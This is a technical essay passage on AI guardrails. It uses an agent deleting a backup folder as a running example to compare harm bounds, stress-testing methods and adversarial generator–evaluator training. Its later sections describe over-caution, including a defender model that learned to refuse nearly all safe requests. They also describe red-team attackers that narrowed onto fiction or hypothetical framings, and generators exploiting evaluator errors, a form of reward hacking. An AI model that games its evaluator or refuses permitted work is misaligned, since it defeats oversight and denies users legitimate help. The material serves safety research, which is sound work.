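The proof is short. Because ĥ has the highest joint score,

P(h\* | D) × P(harm | a, h\*) ≤ P(ĥ | D) × P(harm | a, ĥ)

With enough data, the true hypothesis h\* becomes the most plausible one and remains so. From then on, P(ĥ | D) is no larger than P(h\* | D), and the bound follows.

The bound can fail until there is enough data, and the proposition gives no figure for how much is enough. Suppose somebody has ruled out H4 (the yearly accounting program) and the hidden script in H5 is real. H3 now has the highest joint score, so the bound is 0.10, even though deleting the folder is certain to wipe every server.

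An agent's observations aren't independent draws anyway, because what it sees depends on what it has just done. Proposition 4.3 drops that assumption and also allows hypotheses with identical predictions. In exchange, it holds only with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate that the developers choose:

P(harm | a, h\*) ≤ highest joint score / (δ × P(h\*))

P(h\*) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The bound holds because the inverse of that hypothesis's posterior, 1 / P(h\* | D), on average never rises as data come in. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a share has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching twenty times its purchase price, since otherwise you could buy it, wait for that price and expect to make money. Likewise, the posterior of the true hypothesis has at most a 5 per cent chance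 of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior.

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 on the truth, the formula multiplies the highest joint score by 1 / (0.05 × 0.01), or 2,000. In the server example the highest score is H4's 0.0171, so the upper bound on the true probability of harm is 34, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound would be uninformative even without H4, because H1, the hypothesis that nothing is wrong, has a joint score of 0.0007 and alone would give a bound of 1.4.

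This also gives a value for the threshold in Bengio's February 2024 search, which rejects an action if any joint score exceeds it. To be 95 per cent sure that the true risk is below 0.02, the developers would have to set the threshold at 0.00001, and H5's joint score is a hundred times that.

### Where the cutoff falls

Proposition 4.5 replaces the multiplication with a cutoff, α. List the hypotheses from most to least plausible, and keep the nth one if

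P(hₙ | D) ≥ α × (P(h₁ | D) + … + P(hₙ | D))

A hypothesis is in the set if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(h\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis h\* always stays in the set, and the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability predicted by any hypothesis in the set.

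For the backup folder the shares are as follows:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Share | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| H2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| H3 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.10 |
| H4 | 0.019 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.90 |
| H5 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1 |

With α at 0.1, only H1 and H2 remain and the risk is 0.02, so a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.02 lets the agent delete the ledgers. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps three hypotheses and raises the risk to 0.10. Lowering it to 0.01 keeps four and raises the risk to 0.90.

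None of these values of α provides a strong guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.01 on the true hypothesis, α has to be below 0.0005, which keeps all five hypotheses and gives a risk of 1. An α of 0.01 would provide a 95 per cent guarantee only if the true hypothesis had a prior above 0.2, and an α of 0.05 can't provide one at all. The developers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they don't know its prior and in practice would have to choose α by judgement.

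The cutoff does protect against large numbers of improbable hypotheses. When the most plausible hypothesis has a posterior of 0.70, an α of 0.01 can admit at most 36 hypotheses, and it excludes all 32,768 delayed disasters because each has odds of one in a million. But like a probability floor, the cutoff also excludes a real hazard if it is split into enough versions.

The cutoff also changes how much a harm-seeking generator can raise the risk by exploiting errors in the plausibility estimator. Plausibility no longer matters inside the set, so the generator does best with the most harmful hypothesis that just clears the cutoff. Suppose the estimator gives H5 a posterior of 0.012 instead of 0.001. With α at 0.01, H5 enters the set and the risk rises to 1, while the posterior-average harm probability would rise only from 0.031 to about 0.041. The difference would be far larger if H5 were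 the only alarming hypothesis, because a small error near the cutoff can raise the risk to its maximum.

Bengio and colleagues consider this bound much stronger than Proposition 4.3, but they warn that working out which hypotheses belong in the set is much harder than estimating posteriors. Testing whether a hypothesis belongs requires the combined plausibility of every hypothesis ranked above it, including those the generator may never have proposed.

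### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in the gambling game from their 2024 paper. A player faces ten slot machines, or arms, each with ten features that are either on or off. The reward from an arm is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a hypothesis. The player starts with all of them equally plausible, learns from every pull, and prefers arms it expects to give high rewards.

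If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 games per setting, each lasting up to 25 pulls.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which forbids an arm if its estimated chance of explosion is above a threshold. The first uses the posterior average. The second uses the hypothesis with the highest joint score, following Proposition 3.3, although the game doesn't satisfy that proposition's assumptions. The third, the α-cutoff guardrail, uses the hypothesis in its set that gives the highest chance of explosion. The fourth uses the true probability, to show what a guardrail with perfect knowledge would achieve.

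The results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the cutoff guardrail rarely forbade anything and the player often died. Riskier play earned more reward up to a point, but at the loosest threshold early deaths began to reduce the reward. With α near 0, the guardrail forbade almost every arm, so the player hardly ever died but earned very little. Loosening the threshold didn't help much, because the guardrail greatly overestimated the risk. The guardrail based on the highest joint score was about as cautious as the cutoff guardrail with α near 0.

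In between, the cutoff performed much like the plain average. At some settings it had more deaths and less reward than the average, and at others the reverse. This is disappointing for a method meant to be safer than averaging, although the average benefited from a correct prior and exact posteriors, which no real guardrail will have.

The paper also measured how often the cutoff's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Since every list has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. For larger values, the estimate was still high enough much more often than guaranteed. However, most of those successes came from arms that weren't very dangerous, so the overall success rate hides the fact that a large α usually underestimated the risk for arms with a fifty-fifty chance of exploding.

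Even the cheating guardrail let the player die often when its threshold was 0.1, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The server guardrail has the same problem on a smaller scale. If every action carries a risk just under 0.02, harm becomes more likely than not after 35 actions.

### What over-caution costs

Another reason Bengio worries less about spurious hypotheses than about missed ones is that spurious ones are easier to correct. A model can check the hypotheses it generates against the data and learn from any that fail.

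This check rules out hypotheses that contradict the data. It can't rule out H5, since a hidden script that nobody has triggered leaves no trace in the logs, and it can't rule out a delayed disaster either. A generator rewarded for the harm its hypotheses describe will produce mostly hypotheses like these, because the check rules out the others.

False alarms also make people more likely to switch the guardrail off. Suppose one action in a thousand would do harm, and the guardrail blocks every harmful action along with 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A reviewer would see about 200 false alarms for each real one. A guardrail that misses one harmful action in ten and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions would produce about 11 false alarms per real one. The first guardrail prevents more harm while it is in use, but if the company stops using it after a month, the second prevents more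 harm over a year.

Nobody has measured how long people would put up with such a guardrail, so we don't know how cautious it can be before they stop using it. The limit probably depends on the job, since the operators of a power station may accept delays that a web developer wouldn't.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor's demonstrations as a remedy, an idea that comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper adds its models of the world to a set, from most to least plausible, until their total plausibility exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β at 0.95 it would keep H1, H2 and H3, and with β at 0.99 it would also keep H4.

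An agent like this avoids anything new, so on its own it might never learn that a new action is safe. Before each step, it decides whether to hand over to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their plausibility, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the mentor acts and the agent watches.

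Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any class of events, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent never causes an event in that class for the first time, no matter how poorly the designers can describe the events that matter. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, and the general version requires far too much computation to run.

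To see how demonstrations reduce caution, suppose the company has many servers set up the same way, and each of the five hypotheses is true of all of them or none. An administrator deletes the folder on one server and nothing goes wrong. Under H4 the chance of that was 0.1, so H4's posterior falls from 0.019 to about 0.002. With α at 0.01, H4 drops out of the set and the estimated risk falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the risk under H3. Because the chance of no harm under H3 is 0.9, it takes 22 harmless deletions to remove H3 from the set.

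Such a demonstration is an experiment on a live system, and if H4 is true, the administrator destroys the ledgers. The theorem covers only the agent's actions, so the mentor could still be the first to cause a disaster. Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who acts to one who only approves or vetoes plans, because people can reliably avoid dangerous sequences of actions that they would not recognise as dangerous in someone else's plan. The mentor is least useful for rare and irreversible actions, which nobody should demonstrate just to gather data.

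Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which learning agents that always prepared for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

### Stress tests inside an entropy ball

Banks have faced the same problem of choosing scenarios for decades. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose if, say, interest rates jumped and house prices fell. Traditionally, experts pick the scenarios. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) point out in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* that the experts may overlook dangerous scenarios (Bengio's missed hypotheses) or choose ones too implausible to take seriously (his spurious hypotheses).

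The alternative is to define a plausible region and have a computer search it for the worst loss. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues took this approach in 2009 and had to solve the problem that the worst loss can depend on how many risk factors the scenario includes. Suppose a loss depends on one normally distributed factor, and the plausible region is the smallest one that contains 95 per cent of the probability. The factor can then move by up to 1.96 standard deviations. If the analysts add nine independent factors that don't affect the loss, the region has to grow in every direction to keep its 95 per cent, and the original factor can now move by up to 4.28 standard deviations. A generator could exploit a similar flaw by padding a written hypothesis with irrelevant details, so developers should check that such details don't make a hypothesis count as plausible.

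Breuer and Csiszár search over whole probability distributions. They start from a best guess P₀ and consider every distribution P within a fixed KL divergence of it, a set called a relative-entropy ball:

maximise Σ P(r) × loss(r), subject to KL(P‖P₀) ≤ k

where r is an outcome and k the radius of the ball. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, give the solution for all but a few awkward cases:

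P(r) = P₀(r) × exp(θ × loss(r)) / Z

The formula is the same as the one from the KL penalty, with θ in place of 1/λ, and θ is chosen so that the divergence is exactly k.

Applied to the folder, the method takes the five posteriors as P₀ and asks how bad the average could be if they are somewhat wrong:

| Radius k, in nats | Worst average harm probability | Weight of H4 | Weight of H5 |
|---|---|---|---|
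| 0 | 0.031 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 39% | 3% |
| 6.91 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The last row illustrates their result that once k reaches −log P₀(worst outcome), the answer is the worst outcome and the ball no longer limits the search. For H5, this happens at 6.91 nats. At smaller radii, the method does what a harm search should, since most of the added weight goes to H4.

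A ball is less reassuring when there is no H4 to find. Suppose the only hypotheses about a harmless action are the ordinary theory and one delayed disaster at odds of one in a million. A ball with a radius of 0.1 lets the disaster's weight rise to 1.2 per cent, and a radius of 1 lets it rise to 9.5 per cent, because the search can use the whole radius even when the evidence supports no harmful hypothesis. A fixed penalty avoids this. A λ of 0.25 gives about the same result for the folder as a radius of 1, but for the harmless action it keeps the disaster's weight at about 0.005 per cent.

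Economists know the two versions well from robust control, a method for making decisions with a model that might be wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, imagine a malevolent second player who picks the model that is worst for the decision maker. In the constraint version the second player must stay within a ball. In the penalty version it can go anywhere but pays for the divergence:

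choose the decision that maximises: minimum over P of (expected utility under P + λ × KL(P‖P₀))

The researchers show how to convert a penalty into a radius and back for any single problem. The choice between them still matters for a guardrail, as the folder and the harmless action show, because it has to apply one setting to thousands of different problems.

The second player's purpose is to help the decision maker by finding a worst case that shows how fragile a decision is. A harm-seeking generator has the same purpose, which suggests a way to choose k. The rival models should be hard to tell apart from P₀ with the available data. If a rival differs by 0.1 nats per log entry, thirty independent entries will on average favour the better model by 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1. A company with a thousand relevant entries should therefore use a much smaller ball, of around 0.003 nats per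 entry. This calibration works only for hypotheses that leave traces in the log, which excludes H5.

Another limit is that a KL ball can't give weight to anything P₀ rules out completely, an objection Breuer and Csiszár mention themselves. If the generator never proposes H4 and the system gives it zero probability, H4 stays at zero whatever the radius, so the method guards against wrong estimates but not missed hypotheses.

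The other limit is that the worst case can be infinite when losses have no upper bound. Breuer and Csiszár prove that this happens for every radius above zero if large losses are common enough under P₀. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, found that moderately heavy tails are enough to cause it, and that another common way to measure the radius is too restrictive and excludes plausible models with even heavier tails. They propose measures between the two. A harm score that is a probability avoids this problem, as it does with the KL penalty.

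Financial researchers have also found it useful to hold constant whatever the data determine. *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation* addresses the risk that a trading partner defaults just when it owes the most. The method leaves the separate models of markets and defaults unchanged and varies only the connection between them. The resulting worst case can still be too pessimistic, so the researchers add a relative-entropy limit. A hypothesis generator could follow a similar rule, accepting what the logs show about the folder and varying only what they leave open, such as who reads it once a year.

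Regulators have not settled on a single formula for judging scenarios. In November 2025 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, said it judges the scenario for Europe's bank stress test using a range of indicators and models of the economy. It keeps a scenario's severity separate from the losses it causes, because losses also depend on what each bank owns. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) instead derives plausibility from the extremes of the baseline model, so nobody has to pick the shocks by hand.

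### The most likely way to fail

Stress tests fix a level of plausibility and look for the most harm. Aviation engineers have done the reverse, fixing what counts as harm and looking for the most plausible way to reach it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Some failure is almost always reachable in a realistic simulation (for example, another car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment), so finding a failure means little unless it is likely.

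Their method runs a simulator in which a learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as the pilots' next turns. It solves

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, subject to the last state being a failure

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t and xₜ the disturbance. At each step the algorithm earns the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end it gets a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, which tells it when it is getting closer. Once it has found a failure, it gains nothing from a worse one and can only look for a likelier one.

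The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

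One of the three-aircraft failures was a real design problem. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages and the system gives them all the same instruction. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Most of the other failures the search found were very unlikely combinations of events, such as a pilot turning unusually fast while the other aircraft descends unusually steeply.

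For the folder, the equivalent rule is to find the most plausible hypothesis with a harm probability above, say, 0.5. That is H4, with a posterior of 0.019. The search won't return H5 while H4 is available, however much worse H5's outcome is. If somebody rules out H4, the search returns H5 and reports how unlikely it is. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure. It doesn't limit their sum, so thousands of small hazards could still add up to a large risk. With natural logarithms, the bonus for harm must exceed 3.6 for H4 to beat H1, and a one-in-a-million disaster needs a bonus of nearly 14.

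A search can return failures that are likely but not useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two self-driving cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures that the standard method returned, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers added a reward for failures that differed from earlier ones, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25, but in four the car braked too little and in six one car followed another too closely. In a separate test with one car, they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules beforehand. The search then found cases such as a car that failed to stop because of faulty sensor readings.

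A harm search can also turn up harm that the agent's action doesn't cause. "The disks are old and will fail next month" is plausible and predicts a loss of data, but the loss happens whether or not the agent deletes the folder. Lee and colleagues offer a way to exclude such cases. Their differential version runs two simulators with the same random numbers, one with the new system, ACAS X, and one with TCAS, the older system it replaces, and rewards the algorithm for making only one of them fail. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A harm search could likewise reward the hypothesis generator only for harm that the action causes.

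Aviation also provides evidence about over-caution, because its engineers try to limit unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues note that designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but that it would then alert pilots more often, which isn't worthwhile for such rare events. The trade-off isn't fixed, though. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X lowered the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent across several sets of simulated encounters, and it cut the number of alerts by about half on another set. A better guardrail might similarly reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, which changing α cannot do.

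All of this depends on a good model of what is likely. The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on radar data from across US airspace. But the model made sudden dives towards another aircraft look more likely than they are, because the simulator left out the early warnings pilots receive about nearby traffic. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers also flew scripted encounters with real aircraft, then tested the version of ACAS X for large aircraft across the United States for nine months. There is no comparable record of how often former employees hide scripts in backup folders, so a hypothesis generator's plausibility estimates will be much less reliable.

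## Training the generator and the evaluator against each other

In the setups described so far, the evaluator mostly stayed the same while the generator learned, which gave the generator time to find the evaluator's errors. Developers can collect the hypotheses that fooled the evaluator, label them correctly and retrain it on them. These hypotheses are useful because ordinary incident reports contain few of the texts that an evaluator gets wrong. The developers can then train the generator against the retrained evaluator and repeat the process. However, each model's training now depends on the other model, which keeps changing.

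### One round of training

Take the harm scorer that overreacts to "gone for good". One round has four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of hypotheses, many of which use the phrase.
2. People, or a slower and better-informed model, label a sample. For the harm scorer, they decide whether the action would do harm if the hypothesis were true. Under H1, where a new backup system has replaced the old copies, it almost certainly wouldn't. For the plausibility estimator, they judge how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. With H4, the yearly accounting program, somebody may have to open the program's settings.
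3. The developers add the labelled cases to the evaluator's training data and retrain it, so that the phrase stops raising the score.
4. The generator trains against the new evaluator. The old trick no longer pays, so it learns another one or finds a real hazard.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, ran such rounds on models that score the quality of answers. Their generator earned its reward from disagreement between two of these models. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, the reward was

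R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ was higher than an ordinary answer gets

R₁ − C otherwise

With λ at around 10, the generator scored highest with answers that the second model rated very poorly. Because the constant C was large, the generator first had to get a high rating from the model under attack.

The generator found flaws in three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 per cent of the attacks. One model overrated answers that repeated the question, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation. To repair reward models of their own, the researchers added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the training data, marked each as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could then be trained against the repaired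 model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse, although their peak quality rose only a little. The process took three times as much computing.

The method assumes that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it strongly enough, and nobody labelled those 1,000 answers by hand. This assumption would be dangerous in a harm search. Suppose one harm scorer correctly gives H4 a score of 0.9, and a second, trained on few accounting failures, gives it 0.05. The method would treat H4 as a false alarm and train the better scorer to score it low. Bukharin and colleagues also point out that the method misses any error that both models make.

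### Retraining the target instead

Retraining can also make a generator look for something new after it succeeds. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) did this in red-teaming by retraining the target model while leaving the harm classifier unchanged. Their generator, a generative flow network, trained for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps, the researchers taught the target to refuse the prompts that had worked so far, reset the generator to its starting point and cleared its memory of past attempts. They kept all the successful prompts in a separate pool, which they used at the end to train the final target.

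To compare this with training the same network against a fixed target, they hardened one copy of a small model with each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The new method's prompts succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time, and the old method's 0.07 per cent. The first figure varied widely across the three runs (standard deviation 26 percentage points), but the averages over four target models, 28 and 0.2 per cent, show the same pattern. When attacked with prompts from six methods, the models hardened with the new method resisted 99.71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 91.00 per cent for the old one. The retraining added only 6 per cent to the training time.

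These numbers rely on the same classifier that supplied the reward, so we can't tell from them whether the generator exploited the classifier's errors. One of the published successes is a routine medical question, which suggests the classifier counted some fairly innocent exchanges as harmful.

The idea doesn't carry over directly to hypotheses, because a harm search has no target to patch. Once a target has learned to refuse a prompt, the prompt is less dangerous. Proposing H4 doesn't make it less probable, so an evaluator is wrong to mark it down for being repeated. To move the generator on to new hypotheses, the developers can check H4 and add the result to the evidence, which justifies any change in its posterior. Or they can leave the evaluator alone and stop rewarding the generator for hypotheses already on a list.

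### A game that never settles

The basic instability appears in a game with two numbers. One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be small, and the other chooses y and wants it to be large:

min over x, max over y of xy

Let x be how much the evaluator overrates stories of sabotage compared with stories of accidents, and y how much more often the generator writes about sabotage than about accidents. If x is positive, sabotage stories score higher, so training the generator raises y. Once y is positive, the evaluator is trained on many overrated sabotage stories, which lowers x. When x falls below zero, accident stories score higher, the generator switches to them, and training corrects the evaluator in the other direction. The only resting point is x = y = 0, where the evaluator overrates neither kind of story relative to the other.

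If both players move at the same time with step size η, then

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these gives

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step takes the players further from the resting point. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from it by √1.01, so they are 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps as at the start, and 145 times as far after 1,000. They go around it about once every 63 steps.

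Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Ten times as many steps of size 0.01 still increase the distance by 5 per cent. Reducing only one player's step size has a similar effect, because the growth depends on the product of the two step sizes. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) notes that this method fails on every game of this multiplicative kind, and that confining x and y to a fixed range doesn't make them settle.

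The players do better if they take turns, so that y responds to the new x instead of the old one. If they start at a distance of 1 from zero and take steps of 0.1, their distance stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, but they circle forever. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the average of their positions approaches zero. This is less useful for neural networks, because averaging the weights from a whole training run can produce a model that makes no sense.

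Two other changes make the players themselves settle. *Interaction Matters* (2018) describes update rules that do this, including one that extrapolates from the last two steps. With steps of 0.1, that rule reduces the distance to about 0.61 after 100 steps. Adding a small penalty for each player moving away from zero (0.05x² and 0.05y²) gives about the same result. A KL penalty towards a reference model works similarly, but nobody knows that the reference model is the right answer in a harm search, as zero is in this game.

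Real training is far more complicated than this game, and it sometimes stabilizes. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an attacker and a defender (their names for the generator and the target), and the rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. The game shows only that two models can each improve against the other at every step without making overall progress.

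### What goes wrong and how to see it

**Training can cycle between old exploits.** For example, the evaluator learns to discount sabotage stories but forgets this while learning about accidents, and the generator returns to sabotage. The current scores rise and fall during a cycle, but they can also do so on the way to a stable result, as the Microsoft experiment shows. A better check is to save the generator's output from every round and test the current evaluator on all of it. If hypotheses from round 1 fail to fool the evaluator in round 3 but fool it in round 6, training is cycling.

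Adversarial training can produce an evaluator that calls everything the generator writes harmless. Suppose 980 of the generator's last 1,000 hypotheses are false alarms and 20 describe real hazards. An evaluator that recognises the generator's style and calls everything in that style harmless is right 98 per cent of the time but misses all 20 hazards. Its high accuracy and the generator's falling reward both look like success. The warning sign is a drop in the share of real hazards that the evaluator catches.

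Defenders in red-teaming have the opposite problem, since a model trained only on attacks can win by refusing everything. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that one form of adversarial training reduced a model's compliance with safe requests from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. In their method, one model plays both attacker and defender, and half of the attacker's starting requests are harmless. The attacker earns reward for keeping the original intent, and it also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request. An evaluator of hypotheses needs the same balance. Its training should include both real hazards and false alarms written in the generator's style, and should penalise each kind of error.

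Once a generator finds a kind of story that works, repeating it is the easiest way to get more reward. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three runs of 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates followed by one defender update. Diversity was measured as the distance between language-model embeddings of attacks on the same goal. By the end, it had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its starting value, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen from 4 per cent or less to between 58 and 85 per cent. One broad approach, presenting the request as fiction or as a hypothetical, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63 per cent of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates.

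This collapse is easy to miss. In two runs, diversity rose by 41 and 66 per cent before falling. Near-duplicates made up only 13 to 21 per cent of the final attacks, so a filter for repeated text would have missed most of the narrowing. Part of the decline may come from the attacks growing longer, since after adjusting for length, 68 to 72 per cent of the original diversity remained. Tava also stopped the runs after seeing interim results, which makes the figures look more certain than they are.

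Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar collapse. One technique kept the attacker's choice of individual words varied but left its dominant strategy unchanged, so developers should count kinds of story as well as measure differences in wording. They can also reward variety directly, but *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that such a reward helped on unfamiliar tasks in one setting and made training collapse in others.

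The evidence conflicts on whether retraining the other model prevents collapse. Liu and colleagues found that 86.3 per cent of attacks against a fixed defender used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Tava's attacker narrowed its range of tactics even though its defender was learning. That defender may have learned too slowly to push the attacker towards new tactics, since the attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4 to 40 per cent. But a slow defender doesn't explain the Microsoft result, where the defender did catch up. Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so the attacker might have narrowed even more without the retraining.

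Even when training is framed as a game in which one model's gain is the other's loss, the generator and the evaluator can both improve on their own measures while the system gets worse. Suppose the judge that labels the hypotheses overrates long chains of consequences. The evaluator learns to agree with the judge, so its measured accuracy rises, and the generator scores higher by writing longer chains. Nothing in the training log looks wrong because both models are improving on the measures it records.

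Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, came across something like this. They trained an attacker and a defender at the same time, with a judge that compared two outputs and picked the better one. In a variant, the judge gave each output a score by itself. The rewards of both players then looked *better*, but the defender did much worse on outside tests. (The rewards in the two runs came from different judges, so they weren't really comparable, which is part of the danger.) The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three public benchmarks:

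| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The only way to notice shared drift is to test both models on material that neither they nor their judge helped produce. Liu and colleagues did this with other judges and with benchmarks with fixed labels, and most of the improvement held up. Their self-play theorem guarantees safe responses if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone, but "safe" there means safe according to the reward model.

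### The lesson of the unsolvable maze

These failures are worse if the generator's reward is simply the opposite of the evaluator's. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker with such a reward can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which counts as a bad response but teaches nothing. A hypothesis generator could similarly win by writing stories too confusing for any evaluator to judge.

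*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with mazes. One program designs the mazes, and an agent learns to solve them. If the designer gets more reward when the agent does badly, its best move is to wall off the goal, so the agent fails every time and learns nothing.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The designer's reward is the difference between the two agents' results in the same maze, an estimate of the first agent's regret:

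regret = second agent's return − first agent's return

Return is the total reward an agent collects. A walled-off goal gives both agents zero, so the designer also gets zero. The designer is rewarded only when it builds a maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet. Because agents get more reward for quicker solutions, the designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that still defeats the first agent, and the mazes get harder as that agent improves. On two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained this way succeeded in 40 and 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 and 0 per cent for agents trained with the hostile designer.

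For hypotheses, the simplest version of regret is the harm probability of the proposed action minus that of the best alternative under the same hypothesis. The subtraction removes harm that the action doesn't cause, as the paired simulators did in aviation. But H5, the hidden script, keeps its full score of 1 because leaving the folder alone would prevent the disaster, so this regret still has to be multiplied by plausibility.

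A closer parallel to PAIRED compares two evaluators. The guardrail's ordinary evaluator takes the place of the first agent, and a better-informed one, with more time and access to the company's records, takes the place of the second. With J for the joint score each of them gives, the generator would earn

J(better-informed) − J(ordinary)

Suppose the ordinary evaluator has never encountered a program that runs once a year and gives H4 a posterior of 0.001, while the better-informed one gives it 0.019. With a harm probability of 0.9, the generator's reward is 0.0162. If both evaluators correctly give H5 a posterior of 0.001, the reward for H5 is zero, and it is almost zero for a delayed disaster with odds of one in a million. Adding the words "gone for good" to H1 lowers the reward by about 0.35, because they mislead only the ordinary evaluator. Reversing the reward's sign, roughly as Bukharin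 and colleagues did, would favor such false alarms instead. Developers need both missed harms and false alarms for retraining, but only missed harms belong in a warning about an action.

The analogy fails because the second agent proves that a maze is solvable by reaching the goal, whereas a high score from the better-informed evaluator doesn't prove that a hazard is real. The generator can earn just as much by fooling that evaluator as by finding a real hazard. PAIRED also trains the second agent to increase the regret. This is safe in a maze, where the agent can do so only by solving the maze better, but an evaluator with the same incentive would learn to call H5 plausible. The better-informed evaluator must therefore learn from correct labels and never from the generator's reward. An estimator that never trains on the consequences of its answers is a stricter version of this approach.

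Regret also ignores problems that both evaluators miss. In a maze this is intended, since an agent can't learn from an impossible task, but a company with a real hidden script would want to know about it even if both evaluators missed it. The theorem behind PAIRED also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, where the first agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents doesn't always converge.

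### Which remedies help

Freezing the evaluator during each round gives the generator a fixed target and makes it clear which change caused which result. The direct evidence that this helps is weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues switched between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 4.9 to 6.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training can also be unstable with a frozen evaluator, as Kwon and colleagues found with a classifier that never changed. Long rounds also give the generator more time to exploit the current evaluator's flaws.

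The evaluator's learning speed is a compromise. Slow updates dampen the circling, but if the generator keeps winning, training doesn't push it towards new stories, as may have happened in Tava's runs. If the evaluator learns too fast, it can win before the generator has found anything worth learning from. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this when both models started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

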